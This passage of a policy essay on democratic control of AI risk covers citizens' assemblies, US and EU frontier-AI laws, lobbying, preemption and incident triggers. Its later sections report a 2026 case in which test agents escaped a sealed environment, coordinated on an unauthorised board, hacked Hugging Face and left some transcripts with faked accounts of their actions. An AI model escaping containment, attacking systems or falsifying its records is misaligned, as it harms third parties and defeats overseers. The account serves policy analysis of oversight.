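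A referendum gives every voter an equal say, and legislators find the result hard to ignore. In California, they can't amend a law that voters passed by initiative unless the measure allows it or the voters agree. This protects the law from lobbyists but also makes its mistakes hard to fix, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes every few months. The United States has no national referendum, but local votes on AI are already common. In November 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Those votes decided where companies may build, so a company that one town rejects can try another.

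Governments can also choose to buy AI only from developers that meet a standard. This doesn't require a new offence, but a developer can avoid the standard by giving up the contract.

### How much power a process transfers

All of these routes can give the public a lot of power or very little. The Democracy Levels framework, by Ovadya and colleagues, grades how far an authority such as a company or a regulator has handed a decision to a democratic process. It is modelled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, and its running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

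| Level | Role of the democratic process | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company writes them alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | The public makes recommendations, which the company interprets |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | The public's rules apply unless the company vetoes or amends them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must apply the public's rules if it feasibly can |
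| 4 | Starts automatically | A set event, such as a planned deployment, triggers a binding process |
| 5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions, and it can make a decision binding for a limited time, such as two years. Anthropic's experiment with public principles was at level 1, because the company decided what to do with the results.

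A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, a binding process only commits everyone to a bad decision. They would also judge the quality of the process, the authority's ability to bind itself, and whether the public knows about the process and trusts it. The exception for infeasible decisions at level 3 is another concern, because the developer still has a veto if it decides what is feasible.

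The step from level 3 to level 4 may matter most for a limit on catastrophic risk. A company or ministry that has promised to obey the public can still avoid an unwelcome answer by never asking. It couldn't avoid asking if the law required an assembly whenever a developer reached a certain capability threshold.

The framework is less informative about elected governments. A parliament that takes advice from an assembly and a company that does the same are both at level 1, but voters can remove the parliament.

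### A citizens' council for model constitutions

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes that a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans choose three model constitutions, the documents in which developers set out the values and rules they train a model to follow. Only models trained on one of the three would qualify for federal contracts.

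Council members would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select constitutions rather than draft them. Developers, non-profits, universities and any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures could submit candidate constitutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would analyse the submissions and study how models trained on each constitution behaved. CAISI couldn't choose among the submissions, but it could recall the Council and suggest amendments if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. Later Councils could keep, amend or replace the constitutions they inherited.

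The design addresses some weaknesses of a one-off assembly. Three months is far longer than the four days the Swiss members had, and a Council that is still sitting can respond to new evidence. Its choice would bind the government as a buyer, which puts it at about level 3, and CAISI's power to recall it has some features of level 4. But experts in government and industry would write the training materials, so the companies being judged would help to train the Council's members.

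Frazier expects few developers to give up federal business, and he thinks large firms would come to prefer models that met the same standard. That is plausible if following the constitution costs a developer little, but less plausible if it costs a lot. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is not much to companies that earn billions.

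A constitution also governs how a model behaves, not whether a company should build it. A developer could adopt all three of the Council's documents and still train a model so capable that it could cause a disaster if someone stole it or its training went wrong. Frazier doesn't claim that the documents would prevent this, since his aim is public oversight of models' values. The government could use the same method for risk by refusing to buy from any developer that exceeded a publicly chosen limit, but a company racing to build a much more powerful system might well accept losing those sales.

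### Why Ireland's assembly led to a law

In 2016, the Irish parliament set up a citizens' assembly of 99 members and a judge as chair to consider several topics, including the constitutional ban on abortion. After five weekends, 87% of the members voted against keeping the ban unchanged, and 64% voted to allow abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee studied the assembly's report and recommended repeal. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved repeal in a referendum, and a law permitting abortion on request up to twelve weeks of pregnancy took effect in January 2019.

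France's climate convention had a less orderly ending. President Macron had promised to pass its proposals on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The 150 members produced 149 proposals, and he set aside three of them at once. What happened to the rest depends on who is counting:

- The French environmental news site Reporterre found in March 2021 that the government had taken up about 10% without weakening them, or around 15 proposals.
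- Slugger O'Toole, a Northern Irish political blog, puts the share implemented "in full or in part" at roughly 58%, or about 86 proposals, without naming the study behind the figure.
- The government spoke of about a hundred proposals that it had carried out or begun to carry out.

Much of the difference comes from partial adoption. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but parliament set the limit at two and a half hours, so only a generous count includes that proposal. The dates also matter, because Reporterre published its count before parliament passed the main climate law in July 2021. All three counts give a minor administrative change the same weight as a major tax. The convention's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

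Slugger O'Toole credits the French convention's influence to the president's backing and a budget about ten times that of Britain's climate assembly, which parliamentary committees had commissioned. That may explain why France did better than Britain, but not why Ireland had a clearer result than France. The Irish members had to answer a question that a legislature could put to voters almost unchanged, and constitutional amendments already required a referendum, whereas French ministers could pick from a long list. Irish opinion had also been moving towards reform for years, so the assembly was probably not the only cause.

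Irish voters don't always follow an assembly's recommendations. In March 2024 they rejected two constitutional amendments on family and care, with 67.7% and 73.9% voting No. Both amendments originated in an assembly on gender equality, although the government had changed the wording. A referendum protects the public from an unrepresentative assembly, but it can also defeat a good recommendation that ministers have rewritten badly.

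An assembly on AI risk should send parliament a single limit, written in a form parliament can enact, and parliament should promise beforehand to vote on that text by a set date. Describing a risk limit as "partly adopted" would be especially misleading. If the assembly chose 1 in 100,000 and parliament enacted 1 in 1,000, the law would allow a hundred times the risk the assembly chose.

### What the laws on frontier AI require

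No legislature has enacted a numerical limit on the risk of an AI catastrophe. California came closest to a binding limit of any kind in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have prohibited developers from releasing any that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and that smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

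California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It dropped the earlier bill's prohibition but requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state and follow their published safety frameworks. Developers still choose the thresholds in those frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban, cut the penalties and brought the text close to California's.

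| Law | Harm that it covers | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | Courts, by deciding what is "unreasonable" | Outside auditors and the attorney general | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The developer | The attorney general, helped by incident reports | $1 million per violation |
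| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Courts, by deciding what is "unreasonable" | The attorney general | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | Close to SB 53 | The developer | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | The developer, under the eye of the EU's AI Office | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

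"Unreasonable" is vague, and developers could fairly complain that they wouldn't know what it meant until a court ruled. But a judge or jury, rather than the company, would have decided what counted as unreasonable. Both states gave up that outside judgement to get laws their governors would sign.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Developers that sign it promise to define criteria for acceptable risk, and not to go ahead with a model that doesn't meet them. So the EU makes companies state a limit, which the American laws don't clearly do, but each company sets its own. The AI Office can object, demand changes and, in a serious case, restrict a model or order its withdrawal. It could use those powers to push companies towards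 a common limit, but its officials would then be choosing that limit unless the European Parliament and the member states gave them one.

SB 53's definition of catastrophe has no upper bound, like the British nuclear limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people, so a developer may treat a cyberattack that seriously injures 51 people the same as a plague that kills everyone. The definition requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but does not specify how likely it must be. Under the statute, two companies could fully follow their own frameworks while one accepted a thousand times as much risk as the other.

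The penalties are also small. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation that caused harm, which is $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, or 0.1% of the cost of a billion-dollar model. An EU fine could reach €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

State legislatures have since paid more attention to checking. California passed laws on auditing in 2026, and Illinois passed its own frontier AI bill, SB 315. Outside audits are an improvement if the auditor is independent, but an auditor needs a standard to check against. Suppose a company's framework accepts any risk the company believes the benefits justify. An auditor could confirm that the company followed its framework, but the public would still not know whether the chance of a million deaths was 1 in 100 or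 1 in a million.

A legislature could fill this gap by adding a clause that forbids a developer to train or release a model unless an independent assessor agrees that the total risk is within a stated limit. An assembly could set the limit, and an agency could set the method of assessment. Companies would object that the clause could amount to a ban because the risk estimates are so uncertain. They might be right, but legislators would at least have to vote openly on that possibility.

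### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies have an interest in who writes these laws. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the November 2026 US elections. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife Anna. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has had substantial support from Anthropic. Developers and donors on both sides had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't have to name their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

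| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Advertising and other direct spending for or against candidates | $37.3 million | $23.3 million (undated count) |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

The totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The direct spending figures come from two trackers based on official filings, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and its companion page on Public First. Direct spending is lower than the totals because it leaves out staff, issue advertisements, and transfers between committees. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* reports that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52 million by mid-October,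 $47 million of it to other committees. Adding those transfers to the advertising they paid for would count the same money twice.

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is less impressive given where it spent. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that, according to official records analyzed shortly before the vote, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the candidates in safe seats would have won anyway. In South Carolina's Senate race, Leading the Future spent about $5 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline."

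The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in the Democratic primary for a U.S. House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat didn't go to an opponent of regulation. But legislators in other states who are considering sponsoring a similar law could easily take Bores's loss as a warning.

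Many voters may not have realised that the money behind some campaign ads had anything to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examines more than 300 online advertising campaigns. One ad praises a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", while another calls a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who wins on such a message has no mandate from voters on AI, even though the donor cares about it.

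Still, it is hard to show that the money bought any policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. NDTV Profit quotes a former White House adviser who thinks members now fear those voters more than the industry's spending.

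Money probably has more effect when used to block laws than to pass them. A bill needs both chambers of Congress, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so its opponents can stop it at any one of these steps. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 senators in January and at least 259 of the 435 members of the House. They would need four more votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and about 31 more in the House to override a veto.

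On both sides, Public First's and Leading the Future's, a few rich donors chose which candidates to help. Public First's position is closer to public opinion as measured by polls, but that does not make its spending democratic. Anthropic, which has donated $40 million to Public First's parent group, also has a commercial interest in the rules that its rivals must follow. It stipulated that its donations could not pay for election work, but this restriction has limited force because money that covers a group's other costs can free up other donations for elections.

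### Federal attempts to override state laws

States have passed most of the American laws on frontier AI, so opponents can defeat those laws all at once by persuading the federal government to override them, which is called preemption. The industry has a reasonable argument for this, since companies sell the same model in every state and conflicting rules are expensive, above all for small firms. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue that it assumes would come from faster adoption.

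There is also a democratic argument for a national rule. A catastrophe would kill people in Wyoming as well as California, but only Californians elect California's legislature. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who defends state laws, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This argument supports replacing state laws with a national limit, but not abolishing them without a replacement.

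The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. President Trump then sought a similar result without Congress. His December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Critics argue that a president can't cancel a state's law by decree, but pressure can still lead a state to change its own law. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one before any judge had decided the case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

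Fiefia had a similar experience in Utah. His bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed in the Senate. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting senator of his own party with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to reintroduce the bill.

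The dispute has now moved to the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Such duties make up most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. After the election, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. Obernolte has not yet agreed.

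A federal floor would let a state adopt a strict limit on risk even if Congress didn't. It would also leave courts to decide which law is more protective, which won't always be clear. For example, one law might require yearly audits of a few developers, while another might require lighter checks on many.

### Dependence on developers and AI persuasion

Regulators need information to enforce even a well-written law. Developers run most of the tests on their own models, see most incidents first and employ many of the people who understand the models. A legislature can require companies to report incidents, but a company has some freedom to decide what counts as one, and an official who has never examined the model can't easily challenge that decision.

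Governments that use AI systems in their own work may become even more dependent on developers. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that when a government buys a frontier model, some authority over values passes from elected officials to the developer, because the developer's constitution shapes what the model will do. They call this normative centralisation. Frazier's Council is meant to solve the same problem.

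AI can also overwhelm the procedures that agencies use to hear from the public. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a comment process that checks everyone's identity. Officials have tended to read a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cares and knows something, but it is no longer evidence of either if a model can write it in seconds. Officials may then badly misjudge what the public wants, even though no single letter is fraudulent. Random selection is much harder to flood because an assembly's organisers choose whom to ask, but Frazier's 100,000 electronic signatures look more vulnerable.

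Referendums face a similar problem. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) describes an imaginary European country in 2029 where an AI system drafts an initiative on deporting migrants, finds the people most likely to sign it and argues for it online while posing as thousands of citizens. The initiative passes with 58% of the vote. People already do all these things without AI, but they need money and months of work. Altman regards citizens' initiatives as safety valves for public anger and fears that cheap automation could make them a source of instability.

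Good evidence shows that AI systems can persuade people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations make this stronger evidence than a survey, because people can easily tell a researcher that they have changed their minds when they haven't.

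An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults, covering more than 700 political issues. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is a problem for a vote on AI risk, where most voters can't check the claims themselves.

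Neither study shows that AI can swing an election. The participants had agreed to take part, whereas voters can close the window, and in a real campaign both sides would have the same tools. A donation to charity also differs from a vote on a subject people have argued about for months. But acceptable AI risk is a new, technical subject on which few people have firm views, and persuasion usually works best on such subjects.

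The companies affected by a limit would also own the chatbots that many voters would ask about it. Without lying, a company could change the result of a close vote if its model described the benefits of AI in detail and the dangers only in general terms, and each voter would see only their own conversation. The law that calls the referendum could require developers to let independent testers ask their models the same questions throughout the campaign and publish the answers.

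## How to decide in time

Even a well-designed law on AI risk may arrive after the danger it addresses. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why laws on technology so often come late. His explanation, now called the Collingridge dilemma, is that while a technology is new, a society can easily change its course but can't foresee most of its harms. Once the harms are obvious, so many people and firms depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

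The European Union's AI Act shows how hard it is to act early. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021, published 19 months before ChatGPT was released, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations, but by the time the rules took effect, millions of people were using the models at work.

Collingridge advised people to prefer reversible decisions and to keep looking for mistakes. This works well for chatbots in schools, where a government can try a rule and change it after a year. Nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction, but a temporary halt to a dangerous project is reversible, so his advice favours halting early when the evidence is unclear.

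### The gap in speed

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, tracks how long a task AI systems can complete. It measures each task by the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, then over *T* months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/D).

If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every four months, it becomes 2^6 = 64 times as long during the 24 months a law takes to go from introduction to taking effect. If the best models could do one-hour tasks when the bill was introduced, their successors could do 64-hour tasks when it took effect, or more than a week and a half of full-time work.

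METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for several periods. The UK AI Security Institute calculated another doubling time in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using a stricter METR measure that requires success in 80% of attempts. Anthropic gave a rounded figure in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

| Source and period | Doubling time | Growth in 24 months |
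|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | about 196 days | 13-fold |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 295-fold |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4.2 months | 52-fold |
| Anthropic | about 4 months | 64-fold |

The fastest rate is based on only about two years of data, and a correction METR made to its method in March 2026 lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In May, it gave an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, so its chart can't show whether the trend has continued since then.

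A model with a horizon 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous, and some laws remain relevant as models improve. A ban on helping anyone make a pathogen, for example, applies equally to weak and strong models. But a law that names particular tests or amounts of computing power may be out of date before it takes effect.

The AI Act took much longer than 24 months:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
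| December 2023 | Negotiators for Parliament and the member states agree on the text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment postponing the rules for high-risk uses takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office can enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | New start dates for the high-risk rules, previously August 2026 and August 2027 |

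The European Commission began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026) more than five years after it proposed the Act. Even at the slowest growth rate METR estimates, the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, grew about 900-fold in that period. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) calls the July amendment the first major one to the Act. The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

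Some legislatures are faster. California passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in under nine months. With a doubling time of four months, growth over nine months is almost fivefold. But the governor had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger predecessor, a year earlier.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in a test environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. Without being told to, the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

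METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, assessed the attack. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), they found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scoring them. Most of OpenAI's dates below come from its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

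| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | One agent tries and fails to reach the internet. Others begin leaving each other messages |
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet. Around this time an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity. They advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of a server the agents use, and shuts it down |
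| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and stops the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 3 August | A bipartisan Senate letter calls for federal action |
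| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry |
| 29 September | President Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into AI companies |
| 4 October | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" |
| 3 December | The White House and the companies set deadlines for the accord |

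OpenAI went public the day after it learned its agents were responsible, but at least 56 days after agents had reached the internet. The company concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Hawley accuses it of continuing the tests despite knowing about rogue behaviour. METR's assessment can't settle this, because it mainly covered 7 to 13 July and didn't examine when OpenAI became aware.

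Congress mostly asked questions. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* quotes the August letter's statement that the government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge". Hawley sent 16 detailed questions with a deadline of 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to Axios, Reuters reported the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, which had begun before OpenAI's disclosure.

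The accord came 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. They also promised to prevent models from hacking systems unintentionally, which addresses the July attack directly. But the accord is not a law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who checks it and how.

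At the December meeting, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, 168 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. They will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force must report within 120 days of its announcement, or by about 1 February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the force will reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, so the public will have some input but no power to decide.

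By early December Congress had passed no law in response. Lau and colleagues report that House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to quickly investigate the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. The FRONTIER Act, which would also give the Commerce Department power to halt dangerous AI work, is still under revision. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure but had developed it as part of a broader framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026). TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Senator Sanders intends to revive in January his bill to pause advanced AI.

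### What public authorities could have done sooner

There is no sign that any public authority knew about the agents before Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says Hugging Face disclosed this on 16 July, when the attack was over but its source was still unknown. So the main obstacle to earlier action was a lack of information.

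California's law gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or less if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The legal research group LawAI notes that three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, and thinks it far from clear that the attack was reportable. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, says the attack fell outside the rules. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

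Suppose the law had covered any escape from a sealed test, with the same 15-day deadline. If the 15 days had started when the internal team noticed, around 26 May, the report would have been due on 10 June, a month before the attack. If they had started on 5 July, when OpenAI found the compromised server, it would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Fifteen days may be reasonable for a full report, but a regulator needs a short warning within a day.

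Officials would also have needed the power to stop the tests. The Commerce Department had shown on 12 June that it could stop a model quickly, when it used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). But export controls don't clearly cover tests that an American company runs internally. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, criticises the order as "standardless". An official who can halt one company's product without stated criteria could use the same power to punish the company or help its rivals.

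A June executive order offered even less, setting up voluntary government testing for up to 30 days before release. According to the Brennan Center, a legal institute, developers could apparently release their models over the government's objections. The model behind most of the attack was for internal research, so testing before release would not have applied to it.

The EU AI Act already required developers to report serious incidents involving their most capable models "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). But the AI Office did not gain its enforcement powers until 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues".

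Having the power may not be enough. In September OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about a German wiki that agents had hijacked, but the Commission had not announced any enforcement step when The Next Web published *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes another incident, in May, that OpenAI didn't report, perhaps because the duty is unclear. The Commission's AI Office is also small, and only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

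### How fast a parliament can act

Democracies can sometimes make laws within days. The British government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, the House of Commons passed it through all its stages on 23 March, and it became law on 25 March. The Act was more than 300 pages long and gave officials many powers, including powers over potentially infectious people and public gatherings.

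Members of Parliament had little chance to find mistakes in such a long text. When the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 cases police brought under the Act, it found that every charge was wrong. At the first six-monthly renewal, in September 2020, the Commons debated the Act for 90 minutes and voted 330 to 24 to keep it. Still, most of its temporary powers expired after two years, as Parliament had planned.

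The order that made people in England stay at home came even faster. Ministers issued it on 26 March under a 1984 public health law, rather than that Act, and it took effect at once. The Commons approved it on 4 May, nearly six weeks later. Ministers could act before the vote because earlier parliaments had decided what kinds of restrictions they might impose.

This is good evidence that a democracy can act within days, but the pandemic made it unusually easy to act quickly. People could see the deaths abroad and expected more at home. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, killed nobody. If politicians act quickly only after visible deaths, they may act too late to prevent an AI catastrophe.

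### Slow decisions and fast action

The 1984 law suggests a way to combine careful debate with speed, using the same division of labour that suits citizens' assemblies. The public or its representatives can take a year to set limits, and officials can then act within those limits in hours. If their powers expire after a few weeks, officials have to justify renewing them.

Nobody can directly observe whether a yearly risk exceeds 1 in 100,000, so an agency first has to translate the public's limit into events that people can observe, such as a model failing a particular test.

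How early officials can act depends on which event triggers their powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a planned AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act earlier, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". An earlier trigger prevents more harm but also stops more work that would have been safe.

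### One trigger from threshold to review

Suppose a legislature adopts this rule. If a model in a sealed test reaches the internet without permission, the developer must stop all tests of that model the same day and tell the regulator within 24 hours. The developer may restart the tests only when the regulator accepts its explanation and repairs.

Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to stop around 26 May, about 46 days before agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody would have had to prove that a catastrophe was near, because the escape alone would have required a short halt. The condition for restarting also matters, because OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding the compromised server, and the attack followed within a week.

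If the regulator thought the model too dangerous to restart, it would need a stronger power with more safeguards. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, sets out a detailed procedure. It would require the largest developers to hire an independent verifier. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then issue a provisional order. The days below count from when the developer receives the order.

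| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect. The Secretary must send Congress a copy within 3 days of issuing it |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer waited until day 10 to ask |
| 45 | The order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary makes a new written finding |

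The developer can ask the Secretary to lift the order at any point, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. A court can review a final order but generally not a provisional one, so a mistaken halt could last about six weeks before a judge reviewed it. Such a delay would harm the developer, but letting lawsuits suspend every halt would defeat the purpose of acting quickly.

The bill has no equivalent of the automatic halt in the example. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines catastrophic risk as contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An escape that had so far hurt nobody might not meet that threshold. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the bill, interprets it as requiring developers to report any loss of control, even a harmless one, but allowing a halt only for much larger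 dangers. Under the bill, officials would probably have learned of the May escape but lacked grounds to stop the tests.

The final step is public review. Congress would receive the Secretary's reasons and a report at least twice a year. A citizens' assembly could then judge whether the halt had helped keep risk within the public's limit, and whether the trigger should be stricter.

### How triggers fail

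A trigger is useless if nobody notices the signal or if the person who notices it has no duty to act. On 27 June OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the agents' message board, but the staff on duty let the test continue. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't understand the board's significance in early July. Automatic records can also mislead. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked accounts of the agents' actions, though the fakery was small in scale. Sending alerts to an outside evaluator at the same time would help, because one tired or hopeful employee couldn't decide alone.

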